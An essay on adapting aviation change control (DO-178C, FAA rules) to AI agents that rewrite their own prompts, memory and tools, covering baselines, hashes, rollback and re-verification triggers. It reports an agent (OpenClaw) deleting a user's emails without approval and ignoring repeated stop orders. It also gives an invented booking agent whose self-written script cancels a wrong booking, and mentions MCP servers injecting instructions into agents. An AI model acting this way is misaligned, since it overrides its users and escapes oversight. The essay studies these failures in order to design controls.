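# Change control for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools

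## How certified software is changed, and what a self-editing agent does differently

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to decide on, test, authorise and record changes to an already approved product. It is strictest for safety-critical software, which can injure people if it fails, such as the software for flight controls, infusion pumps and railway signalling. Approval covers one fixed version of the software, and any later change, however small, reopens the question of whether the product is safe.

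Change control developed around products that cannot change themselves, but some AI agents now can. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can act over many steps. Several current systems let the agent make lasting changes to its instructions, memory and tools while it works, often without anyone reading a change before it takes effect.

### Evidence for one identified version

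Software assurance is the work of gathering evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing dangerous. In civil aviation the main standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in December 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts it as one way of showing that airborne software meets the airworthiness rules. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains how to use it. Developers don't have to use this method, but those who do must follow it in every respect that applies.

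DO-178C consists mostly of objectives, the activities that meet them, and the evidence that shows a developer has met them. The number of objectives that apply depends on how severe a failure would be. Safety engineers first work out how the failure of a given function would affect the aircraft, crew and passengers, and this determines the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker |
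|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, possibly serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

"Independent" here means that the person who verifies a requirement or a piece of code must not be the person who wrote it, and the developer must document the separation. From level C to level A, the list of objectives grows by only nine, but the number that need an independent checker (last column) rises from 5 to 30, so the extra rigour near the top of the scale consists largely of independent checking.

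All this evidence applies to only one version of the program. DO-178C requires documented links in both directions between each requirement, the code that implements it, the test that exercises it and the result of that test. Each line of code must trace back to a purpose. If a programmer changes a line, the test results that depended on it no longer describe the current program. The FAA is therefore concerned with identifying which software is installed. Where maintenance staff can load software onto installed equipment, someone must be able to verify the part number of what they loaded, and safeguards must keep anyone from accidentally enabling the loading function in flight.

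The standard also covers settings files, under the name "parameter data items". Such a file influences what the program does without changing the program itself. The developer must either verify the file together with the program or test the program across every value the file could hold. An agent's prompt resembles a settings file, but developers can't test the agent across every possible prompt because nobody can list all the sentences a prompt might contain.

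### The change cycle

Suppose pilots report that a cockpit display gives an altitude warning too late. Somebody files a change request that states the problem and the proposed correction. Engineers then do a change impact analysis, which is a study of what else the correction could affect. The FAA wants this analysis to establish the extent of the modification, its effect on the rest of the software, and the verification the developer must do as a result. An authorised person approves the change, programmers implement it, and testers carry out the verification identified in the analysis. The developer releases the new version under its own part number and summarises the analysis in one of the certification documents, so that later readers can see what changed and why it was considered safe.

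The impact analysis makes the cycle practical, since without it a developer would have to repeat the whole verification after every correction. It is also the main source of risk, because nobody tests for effects that the engineers fail to foresee. Before developers modify older approved software, the FAA therefore also requires them to examine its service history and open problem reports, and to repair any known faults in the process that produced it.

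The steps of this cycle depend on four conditions. Changes must be discrete, so that an engineer can compare the product before and after each one. A person must propose each change and be able to explain the reason for it. Someone else must check it. The product must also stay the same between releases, so that the software on the aircraft is the software that passed in the laboratory. DO-178C does not list these conditions as premises, but if any one of them is missing, some step of the cycle cannot be carried out.

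Aviation allows some software to change after certification. "User-modifiable software" has a part that the aircraft's operator may alter, and the FAA asks developers to build that part to a level at least as high as the one assigned to the software. Medical-device regulators once approved only frozen products, but now clear certain future changes in advance. In both cases, people set the limits on permitted changes before anyone made one.

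### Fixed weights and an editable scaffold

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, and in most deployed agents they stay fixed. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is everything around the weights that shapes what the agent does: prompts, memory, tools, skills (stored procedures the agent can reuse) and control code.

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, define it as the software and configuration that govern a model's execution, and count seven functions in it. The scaffold runs the agent's loop, offers it tools and skills, assembles the text the model sees at each step, keeps memory, shortens that text when it grows too long, hands out work to sub-agents, and enforces permissions and keeps logs. In their notation an agent's behaviour on a task comes from running a model *M* inside a harness *H* in an environment *E*. Self-editing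 then takes a simple form:

*H*ₖ = Update(*H*ₖ₋₁, *B*ₖ)

*B*ₖ is a batch of recorded runs under the previous harness, with any feedback received. *M* does not change. If the update step rejects every proposed revision, *H*ₖ is the same as *H*ₖ₋₁.

Changing an agent's harness can greatly affect its performance even when the model stays the same. In results that Wei and colleagues reproduce from a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, solved 29.89% of the tasks with its initial harness. After an automated optimiser revised the harness's skills and runtime code, including its spreadsheet previews and its recovery from failed tool calls, the same model solved 77.58%. An approval that named only the model would cover both versions of the agent. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the whole implementation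 as the software under development and warns that changing a prompt, a model or an interface can disturb behaviour the developers had previously accepted.

Some systems retrain their own weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes one of them, SEAL, as a model that generates the training material for its own updates. Self-training matters here only as a contrast. A reviewer can compare an edited prompt or script with the previous version, but may need separate controlled experiments to trace a difference in behaviour to a difference between two sets of weights, as Wei and colleagues point out.

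Wei and colleagues count a revision as a self-edit if it draws on the agent's own runs and later runs load it. They exclude logs that are only appended to and the routine shortening of a long conversation under fixed rules. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses much the same criterion, requiring that a stored record feed back into how the agent acts.

*AutoSci* (2026) cites two systems from 2023 that established the idea of a self-editing agent. In Reflexion, an agent described its failures in words and stored them as lessons. Voyager, which played Minecraft, built up a library of small programs it could reuse. By 2026 there were systems for editing every part of the scaffold. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) compares ReasoningBank, which stores and retrieves past experience, with GEPA, which rewrites persistent instructions from feedback, and Meta-Harness, which revises the executable code.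 *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) groups the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, with these systems. In the loop that *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studies, such edits are routine. The agent attempts a solution, an evaluator scores it, a component called the skill writer records the lessons, and the agent decides whether to add any new skills before the next round.

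### A rule in the prompt

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite in which agents serve simulated customers, includes a realistic policy for an airline booking agent. The agent may book, modify or cancel reservations. Before it updates the booking database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The policy lists the updates this rule covers, which are bookings, flight changes, baggage, cabin class and passenger information, but the list omits cancellations.

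Suppose the agent reads the list literally. A customer mentions that they may have to drop the trip, the agent cancels it, and the customer, who was only thinking aloud, complains. The agent reads the record of its failure and adds "confirm before any cancellation" to its prompt. Every later conversation starts with that line in place. This edit raises nearly every question that change control exists to answer, even though DO-178C doesn't apply to the agent and a wrong cancellation strands a traveller rather than endangering an aircraft.

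The story is invented, but real systems do very similar things. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which agents write behavioural rules for themselves after a failure. In the worked example, an agent keeps applying a destructive action to the wrong file and proposes the rule "verify the target ...".

Of the edits an agent can make to itself, a prompt rule fits the change cycle best, because it is discrete and short enough for a reviewer to read in seconds. But it breaks the cycle's assumption about who proposes changes, since the agent that cancelled the trip also diagnosed the mistake and wrote the remedy. Unless something outside the agent checks the rule, it also breaks the assumption about who verifies changes.

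The independent check is the more serious loss of the two. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a version of the old cycle in which AI groups a digital avatar agent's failures, diagnoses them and drafts the edits. A developer then confirms the plan, runs the evaluation and decides whether to keep the result. The first round of edits raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but lowered effectiveness to 84.16. The second round brought both above 92. Two further rounds made one or both measures worse, so the team kept the second version.

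In 16 runs by Tayebati and colleagues, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system kept 1,244. That is about 144 proposals per run, or roughly one for every two or three attempts at a task. No review board can assess rules that quickly, so in their design a program outside the agent decides which ones to keep. This restores a form of independence, but the quality of the decisions depends on what the program measures.

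The other difficulty with a prompt rule is how widely it applies. *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run on one of the benchmark's airline tasks. A customer wanted to move a basic economy booking to a nonstop flight, which first required an upgrade to ordinary economy. After the upgrade, the customer told the agent to go ahead with the switch, but the agent asked whether to proceed. The customer said yes and ended the conversation before the agent could make the change, so the attempt scored zero. A second model, which rewrote the agent's prompt between attempts, then added a rule telling the agent to make a specific change at once when the policy allows it and the customer has clearly approved it. The next two attempts succeeded.

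The cancellation rule, "Confirm before any cancellation", fixes the failure that prompted it, but it could cause the failure that Lou and colleagues observed whenever a customer has already given a clear yes. The sensible reading is "confirm once", but the model has to infer that. In certified software, an impact analysis could follow the links from the changed code to the requirements and tests that depend on it. A sentence in a prompt has no such links, even though it is part of the model's input in every conversation, including those about baggage.

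### An entry in memory

Memory edits look less risky. After a few brisk conversations, the booking agent might store a note that regular customers dislike long recaps, and nobody would file a change request for that.

A line-by-line comparison of versions clearly shows a prompt edit. Stored memories can also be read, but the reader cannot tell how much they will affect a later decision. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested an agent that repeatedly met users who rewarded speed and confidence, and that decided for itself whether to store those interactions. When Tallam restored the agent's original description of itself but left the memories in place, its answers stayed closer to the hasty style than to the careful one it had started with. The experiment used five test questions and another model as judge, so it shows that the effect can occur but provides little evidence of how often.

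The agent's behaviour doesn't change in discrete steps here, because each entry is trivial and the behaviour comes from their combined effect. It also depends on which entries the agent retrieves for each customer, so two conversations on the same afternoon can, in effect, run on different instructions. With a new note arriving every few conversations, an engineer asked to compare "before" and "after" would have to pick an arbitrary moment to call "after". The note about recaps also conflicts with the rule about cancellations, since the agent uses a recap to obtain confirmation. An agent could keep both and follow whichever seemed to fit.

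### A tool the agent writes

An agent that can write code can also give itself new abilities. Wei and colleagues report a demonstration with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a simulated office. Codex received spreadsheets from different regions of a company, in different languages but requiring similar calculations. It wrote tools for looking up and summarising data in batches, and kept them for later tasks. On the first task, the number of tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the time taken rose by 54.9% because Codex had to write the tools. A separate series of measurements showed savings from the second task on, totalling about 110,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) after five tasks. The two sets of figures are inconsistent for the first task, and neither comes from repeated runs, but they show why an agent with repetitive work has an incentive to build its own tools.

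A tool is the self-edit most like conventional software, because it is code with inputs and outputs, and testers have long experience with code. Under DO-178C, however, each line of code must trace to a requirement, and the only requirement behind an agent-written tool is the one the agent inferred. Testing the tool alone is also not enough, because Wei and colleagues note that a changed output, or a change to data that several components share, can spread a fault well beyond the edited module.

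Change control for certified software assumes that the product stays fixed after approval, and a self-editing agent breaks that assumption. Even human-written updates strain it. Ge and colleagues recount how Anthropic's engineers, when they released new versions of the company's research agent, had to account for agents that were halfway through a job. The team ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic across gradually. Those engineers could choose when to release, but an agent that writes a tool in the middle of a task becomes a different product before the task is over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of permissions. Whoever granted the agent its authority looked at one configuration, and the next call may come from another with materially different capabilities. For instance, a coding agent that installs a software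 package can then do anything the package can do.

With the same freedom, the booking agent might notice that it often cancels duplicate reservations one at a time, and write a script that finds and cancels all of a customer's duplicates in a single call. Its prompt would still include the rule "confirm before any cancellation", and the agent would still obey it. But it would ask only once, and after the customer said yes, the script could cancel four bookings, including one that was not a duplicate.

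## Recording the approved version and returning to it

After the script has cancelled the wrong booking, the airline's engineers will want to restore the agent to its earlier state. They can do so only if someone recorded that state in enough detail to rebuild it. Certified software has such a record, called the baseline. It contains the approved version of every part of the product, and engineers can compare later changes with it.

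### From parts to a baseline

Engineers first choose the configuration items, the parts they will identify, version and place under change control. NASA's software engineering handbook counts executables, databases, plans and everything related to safety as configuration items. It also discusses how finely to divide them. Controlling each page of a document separately, for instance, is probably more work than it is worth. The booking agent's developers must also decide whether to treat the prompt as one item or as forty separate rules. Separate rules make it easier to see what changed, but the rules affect one another, so the prompt as a whole needs an identifier too.

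Each version of each item then gets its own identifier, as NASA also recommends. For prompts, code and other files, the most useful identifier is a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. People can therefore use the hash to check that the file they have matches the version number they were given.

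Next, engineers freeze the set as a release baseline, which *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) defines as a collection of specific revisions that nobody can alter afterwards. The baseline lists "prompt, revision 14" instead of "the prompt", so engineers can still rebuild the old agent when the prompt has reached revision 30. The prototype agent registry in *AgentHub* (2025) stores the manifest (the list of items and their identifiers) under its own hash and ties each piece of test evidence to that hash, so engineers can't mistake evidence gathered for revision 14 for evidence about revision 15.

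Finally, someone has to compare the running system with the list. For software that maintenance staff load onto an aircraft, the FAA asks for protection against corruption and partial loading. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for coding agents. Its installer recomputes the hash of each agent definition it fetches and stops if the hash is wrong. A separate lockfile records what the installer put where. By default the key that protects the lockfile is on the same machine, so the check catches botched merges and accidental edits, but a hostile program running under the user's account could read the key and make an altered lockfile pass the check. A self-editing agent often runs under the user's account too, so its baseline should be stored where the agent can't write.

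An FAA report on the reasoning implicit in DO-178C explains what aviation would lose without these practices. If versions had no clear labels, nobody could be sure which one a test result described. Without an archive, investigators couldn't go back to a past version. Unless developers control the tools that build the software, they may be unable to recreate it even from the right source files, because two versions of a compiler can produce slightly different programs. An agent's language model plays the same role as the compiler, so running the same prompt on a different model gives a different product.

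### A manifest for the booking agent

A short manifest for the booking agent might look like this. The details are invented.

| Item | What the baseline records | How to check the running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider's dated model name; request settings such as output format | Compare the name in each response; send test inputs for each setting |
| System prompt | Revision 14 and its hash | Recompute the hash before each conversation |
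| Tool definitions | A version and hash for each of six tools | Recompute the hashes |
| Permissions | Read and change the current customer's bookings; no refunds | Compare with the airline's access-control system |
| Skills | A hash for each stored procedure | Recompute the hashes; log which skills each conversation used |
| Memory | A copy from the day of approval and its hash | The hash matches only until the agent stores a new note |
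| Summariser | Its instructions and the conversation length that triggers it | Recompute the hash; test with long conversations |
| Evaluation set | 50 tasks, four runs of each, and the outcome of every task | Run the tasks again and compare |

Several groups proposed manifests of this kind in 2026. The "agent bill of materials" in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) extends the parts lists that software companies keep for security. It requires the model's name and version, but makes the hash of the initial memory optional. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) adds what the agent is allowed to do, including its level of autonomy, the scope of its credentials and the points where a person must approve an action.

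A manifest of installed parts does not show which ones affected a given conversation. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) therefore proposes a second list for each run, showing which skills were only installed, which the model saw and which it activated. If the booking agent had twenty skills installed and activated three when it cancelled the wrong booking, an investigator would start with those three.

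When the agent edits its own prompt, the hash check fails, as it should, and the gate must either reject the edit or issue a new baseline. Tayebati and colleagues recorded about 78 accepted rules per run. Even at that rate, storing a complete copy of the prompt after each accepted rule takes almost no space. Files such as prompts, tools and skills are easy to baseline, but memory, summarising, hosted models and outside tools are harder.

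### When stored data counts as software

DO-178C's rules on parameter data items, the settings files described earlier, help to decide how strictly to control an agent's memory. *PDI's*, a page by the consultancy AFuzion, quotes the standard's definition, which requires that the file affect behaviour without changing the program and that developers manage it as a separate configuration item. Agent memory meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on whether the developers manage it at all.

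The standard added this category so that manufacturers could change configuration tables without reverifying the whole program. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that this works only if the requirements define the structure and attributes of the data, which sets the limits for testing, and if the program withstands files with an invalid structure.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standard, worked through practical cases in *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020). In one, developers set the values before certification, as with the tables that define what components send one another over a data bus. Any later change to those tables requires an impact analysis, new verification and a new certification. In other cases the values are set later. One example is an engine controller with a pressure sensor that the factory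 calibrates unit by unit. The software is level A, because sensor errors can make the engine flame out. Hundreds or thousands of calibration files are possible, too many to verify in advance, so the requirements fix the size of the calibration table and the range of its values, and the factory checks each unit's file during acceptance testing.

Part of the booking agent's memory could work like the calibration table. If the agent may store a customer's seat preference only as "window", "aisle" or "none", developers can test all three values once and then let the agent fill them in freely. But the note that regular customers dislike long recaps is free text, which has no fixed set of values to test. It can contain anything a prompt can contain, and the model reads both in the same way. Adding such a note is closer to changing the data-bus tables, which reopens the approval.

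The developers might prefer to call such notes user-modifiable, like software that an aircraft's operator is allowed to change. The Forum for Aeronautical Software allows that label only if the data does not adversely affect safety, operational capabilities, crew workload, the fixed parts of the software or any protection mechanism. The recap note fails this test because it conflicts with the confirmation rule, which protects the customer from unwanted changes.

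Verifying free-text notes as parameter data would take a lot of work. The forum's later paper, *Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022), quotes the standard's full criteria. The file may contain only elements that the requirements define, and each element must have the correct value and be consistent with the others. At levels A to C, verification must also cover every element. A competent consistency check would stop the recap note, but someone would have to check each new note against all the notes and rules already in place. It would take less work to let the agent write freely to memory fields that have a fixed set of values, and to send free text through the same gate as prompt edits.

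### Summarising that drops an instruction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, many agents replace its older part with a summary. This step is called compaction. Wei and colleagues don't count compaction as a self-edit if it follows fixed rules, but it can change an agent's behaviour as much as a self-edit can.

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, without her approval. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue explained that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. Her screenshot shows her ordering the agent to stop three times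 between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it continues to run commands to clear out old mail. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to intervene physically to stop it.

There is little doubt that the incident happened, since Yue reported it herself and, according to Fortune (2026), speakers discussed it on the main stage at Mobile World Congress. Its extent and cause are less certain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. Yue blamed compaction but was not sure that was the full explanation. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's instruction files, but in remarks quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wondered whether she had missed one.

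If Yue's explanation is right, a manifest would not have revealed the problem. Her instruction was in the conversation and not in any configuration item, so every hash would have matched before and after the agent lost it. A standing rule is safer in a file that the agent's program reloads at every step. The trial on the small inbox never reached the length at which compaction begins, so it did not test the part of the agent that failed. The manifest above therefore includes the summariser and a test with long conversations.

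### Models and tools that change from outside

Developers can hash a model's weights if they download them, but not if the model is hosted and the weights stay with the provider. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a versioned access point. The customer would still have to trust the provider, but could point to a specific commitment. Some services don't even offer a dated version name. Tallam found no stable identifier for the OpenAI model used to measure how much texts differed in meaning, and therefore planned to archive the raw measurements for others to recompute.

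The settings that a customer sends with each request may also fail to reach the model. When Wang and Qi of the software company Uniphore checked theirs for *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), they found that the company's own gateway was dropping the format from requests for a fixed output format, without giving an error. They recommend testing each setting with an input that would get a different answer if the service ignored the setting, rather than relying on the documentation, because both the provider and the gateway change over time.

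Outside tools are even harder to keep at an approved version. Many agents reach them through MCP servers, programs that offer tools to a model in a standard format. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that such a server can insert instructions into the agent's context while the agent is running. The booking agent's developers could hash the description of an outside seat-map tool and check the hash before each conversation, but it would not cover the text that the server returns later.

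### A baseline for behaviour

Changes that the hashes don't detect may still show up in the agent's behaviour, so the baseline should include a record of that behaviour. In most certified software, a test that passed yesterday and fails today means that something changed. Comparing behaviour is harder for an agent because it can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next even though nothing has changed.

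Wang and Qi measured this variation on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, where a second model plays the customer and adds further variation. They ran an unchanged agent twice and compared the results, which they call a null change. On 20 tasks, 95% of the outcomes agreed (95% confidence interval 89% to 100%). In a separate comparison on 50 tasks, 8% of the outcomes differed (2% to 16%). These figures are noise floors, so a difference of 8% after an edit is not evidence that the edit had any effect.

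A noise floor estimated from a small test set is unreliable. Wang and Qi first measured the share of differing outcomes on 20 tasks and found the result too noisy. Increasing the number of tasks to 50 helped, but running each task more often did not, probably because repeated runs of one task usually ended the same way. They also had to check for missing data, because when a simulation crashed, the benchmark software still listed it in the results, with an empty transcript and no score, and reported no error.

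Each measurement of the booking agent takes 200 conversations, with four runs of each of 50 tasks. The baseline should store the outcome of every task along with the average, because an edit can break some tasks and repair as many others without changing the average.

### Testing a rollback

Rollback means returning the agent to an earlier stored version. Wang and Qi define three measures of how well rollback works. One of their examples is the booking agent's own rule, "confirm before any cancellation".

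- **Re-approval (*g*)** is 0 if the platform kept the old version, so that undoing the edit only means writing the old text back. It is 1 if the old version is gone. Someone must then generate an undo and submit it to the gate, which is the same gate that let the bad edit through.
- **Restoration fidelity (*ρ*)** is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as they had before the edit.
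- **Blast radius (*β*)** is the share of test tasks whose outcome differed from the original agent's while the edit was in use.

Each *ρ* or *β* counts only to the extent that it goes beyond its noise floor. The experiment covered edits to the system prompt, with these results:

| What Wang and Qi tested | Result | Noise floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing back the stored prompt | *ρ* = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
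| Three undos generated without the old prompt | *ρ* = 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.16 lower on average |
| Three accepted edits while in use | *β* = 0.24, 0.28 and 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.17 higher on average |

The first result is unsurprising, since the restored prompt was identical to the original, but it served as the control for the second. In the second test, Wang and Qi hid the old prompt and asked an optimiser to write an undo, as a platform would have to if it had overwritten its only copy. Each undo produced an agent that was measurably different from the original. This evidence is limited because the three undos were close rewrites of one another and were tested on the 30 training tasks, not on the 20 used for the stored copy. The gate also refused all three, so the figures show what would have happened if someone had installed them. Even so, the case for keeping the old prompt is easy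 to accept, because doing so takes almost no resources.

The third result matters more for the airline. While an edit was in use, it changed the outcome of about 17% of tasks beyond the usual variation. Across the three edits, 18 outcomes went from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so the average score barely moved. A dashboard showing only the success rate would have looked normal while dozens of customers got a different result. Rolling back the prompt doesn't change the outcomes for customers the agent has already served. The 17% is a lower bound, since it covers only the test tasks. Wang and Qi note that real side effects such as refunds need separate tracking where the agent calls its tools.

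They conclude from this that a change should go live without human sign-off only if the platform has kept the old version and someone has measured how reliable the verifier is. They apply this rule to tools, skills and weights as well, but tested it only on prompts.

### What stays behind in memory

Wang and Qi define an agent as weights, a prompt, tools and skills. Their agent has no memory that lasts between conversations, and a stored prompt may restore much less of an agent that has such memory. Tallam divides a persistent agent into five layers and scores each on how easily people can observe it and reverse changes to it.

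| Layer | Contents | Observability | Reversibility | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model's weights | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | Trained-in defaults and refusals | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | Role prompts and self-description | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Memory | Stored experience and its retrieval | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Weight-level adaptation | Retraining driven by the agent's own behaviour | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

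The last column combines these scores with two more, for how often the layer changes and how strongly it affects later behaviour:

load = rate of change × downstream effect × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (observability + 0.05)

A self-description changes often but has the lowest load, because anyone can read it and restore the earlier version. Memory's load is thirty times higher. Tallam set the inputs by judgement to illustrate the argument, so the ranking isn't a measurement. Treating memory as hard to reverse is also debatable, since engineers can copy a memory store as easily as a prompt. According to Tallam, the difficulty is that changes spread. A new self-description affects what the agent saves to memory, and those memories remain when someone restores the old description.

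The experiment with the hasty agent, described earlier, gives a figure for this effect. A judge model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the hasty style. The original agent scored 2.0. With the new self-description and the memories gathered under it, the score was 7.0. After Tallam restored the old description and left the memories, it was 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

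(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or 68%, measured on only five tasks. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025 that current models have left far behind, and nobody has shown whether they are more or less susceptible.

Tallam tried to extend the result in a pilot with two other small models, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The pilot used ten tasks and replaced the judge with measures of how far each answer was from the original agent's. By the measure of meaning, 78% and 80% of the shift remained after the description was restored. But the memory in this pilot was a fixed set of 50 technical questions with short answers, none related to the edited description. The short answers may simply have led the models to write less. After the restoration, gpt-4o-mini's replies averaged 575 characters, compared with 1,580 from the original agent. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't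 distinguish the after-effects of the edit from the effect of adding any text, because no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. The pilot also lacks a noise floor, because the original agent's answers were compared only with themselves.

Engineers can plan a rollback without knowing which explanation is right. Restoring the description alone did not bring back the original behaviour, so the safe course is to restore the prompt and the memory together from the same baseline. Restoring yesterday's memory would, however, erase everything the booking agent rightly learned today, such as a customer's new need for a wheelchair. Developers are starting to build tools for this kind of rollback, and *ChronoMem* (2026) presents version control and rollback designed for agent memory.

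### Making recovery a condition of acceptance

The same difficulty arises when engineers want to remove one edit and keep the later ones. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) addresses it in advance by requiring each of an agent's edits to come with an undo. The gate accepts an edit only if its undo works.

Each proposal has four parts: the edit, a program that saves information before the edit, a program that uses this information to reverse the edit, and a list of the parts of the agent that the edit affects. Suppose an edit raises a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds. The saving program has to store the 30. It must also record that the setting existed, because if the agent had no timeout before, the correct undo would be to delete the setting. An edit that inserts a new step at the front of a processing chain needs more, because the undo has to restore the chain's original order.

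The gate then tries the proposal on many variants of the agent. For each variant, it saves the information, applies the edit, runs the undo and compares the result with the starting state. The undo must work on all ten variants used for development and on at least 19 of 20 in each of two hidden groups, one of which contains unfamiliar structures such as deeply nested settings. The system separately tracks what the edit changed, and a proposal fails if its list omits an effect.

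Sah and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, write one edit for each of 600 simulated tasks. Of these edits, 478 improved the agent, but 197 of the 478 (41%) failed the recovery test. A gate that checked only performance would have accepted all 197.

At first, the model repaired none of the 197 failed undos sent back to it, mainly because the commands available for writing an undo covered only settings, prompts, tools and routing. When the experimenters added commands for files, event listeners, network connections and processing order, the model repaired 180 within four attempts. The original commands would have been enough for 48 of the failures, but the model needed better information. It repaired 38 of those once the feedback identified exactly which values were still wrong. All these repairs left the edit itself unchanged, so the agent kept the improvement.

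On 300 new tasks, making the testing stricter by raising the number of development variants from 2 to 20 cut the rate of wrongly accepted undos from 16.8% to zero, but it also cut the share of successful repairs from 49.7% to 35.0%.

In a direct comparison, restoring a saved copy of the affected parts worked better than a generated undo. When later edits had touched other parts of the agent, saved copies recovered all 300 cases and EvoUndo recovered 243. When later edits had touched the same part, saved copies recovered 159 and EvoUndo 131, and EvoUndo never succeeded where saved copies failed. This agrees with what Wang and Qi found for prompts. Selective removal quickly becomes unreliable when edits overlap, since even saved copies failed in nearly half of those cases. An agent that keeps adding rules to one prompt produces mostly overlapping edits, so it is safer to return it to a complete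 earlier baseline and then retest the later edits one at a time.

Sah and colleagues model only the agent's own state. An undo can't reverse what the agent has done through outside services, so those actions need compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one. The airline's engineers can restore the booking agent's last approved baseline and use the hashes to confirm that the cancellation script is gone. But the customer who lost a booking will get the seat back only if nobody else has bought it.

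## Deciding which edits require new verification

Testing the cancellation script before the agent used it would have saved the customer's booking. But the script was one edit among many, and the airline can't repeat its whole evaluation after each one. It needs re-verification triggers, which are stated conditions under which the existing evidence is no longer enough and someone must renew it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such conditions for decades, and the EU's AI Act includes one.

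### Minor and major changes in aviation

Current US regulations, in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, divide changes to an approved aircraft design into minor and major ones. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and major otherwise. A minor change can go ahead under a method the FAA has accepted, before the FAA sees any supporting data. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the change and every area it affects comply with the rules.

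If a major change is also "significant", the manufacturer must generally meet the latest safety rules instead of older ones. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its certification. The FAA's *AC 21.101-1B* (2016) gives examples for small aircraft. Installing an autopilot is usually not significant, but introducing autoland, which lets the aircraft land itself, is significant because it invalidates those assumptions. Changing the number of engines is "substantial", so the manufacturer must demonstrate compliance almost from scratch. The trade association AIA (2022) recommends the same scale for changes that affect an aircraft's security, and counts the areas a change may affect as well as those it alters.

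FAA Order 8110.49 (2003), written to instruct certification staff, explained how to make the decision for software. The manufacturer had to perform whichever of the listed analyses applied to the change. Most of these analyses have a counterpart for agents, and the right-hand column below adapts them to the airline's booking agent.

| What the FAA's analysis covered | What to check when the booking agent edits itself |
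|---|---|
| Traceability: the requirements, code and tests that the change touches | Which prompt rules, skills and test tasks deal with the same subject |
| Spare memory | How much room a longer prompt leaves before the agent starts summarising |
| Spare processing time | Whether extra steps make replies too slow |
| Flow of data and control between components | What the edit adds to memory, and which later decisions depend on it |
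| Inputs and outputs | Which outside services the agent can now call, and with what data |
| Development environment, such as the compiler version | Whether the provider has changed the model |
| Operational characteristics, such as limits and fault handling | When the agent asks, refuses, retries or hands over to a person |
| Partitioning: barriers between parts of the software | Whether the edit can alter permissions or the gate |

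The manufacturer then had to determine whether the change could make the aircraft less safe to operate. The FAA's warning signs included a changed hazard, a smaller safety margin, a heavier workload for pilots, a changed alert and a new function. A few were numerical thresholds, such as having less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time unused.

A change could count as minor if earlier tests covered it. The FAA's examples include a new setting within a range the manufacturer had tested, and a choice among options it had already verified. Manufacturers could not classify a change as minor on this basis if the system had a new use or had caused problems in service. They also could not classify a change by counting lines of code.

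The FAA also let a manufacturer write its own procedure for classifying changes, but the FAA had to approve the procedure and the manufacturer had to follow it for every change. Equipment was not supposed to fly with a change that only the manufacturer considered minor. By the same reasoning, a self-editing agent may suggest how to classify its own edit, but something outside the agent should decide.

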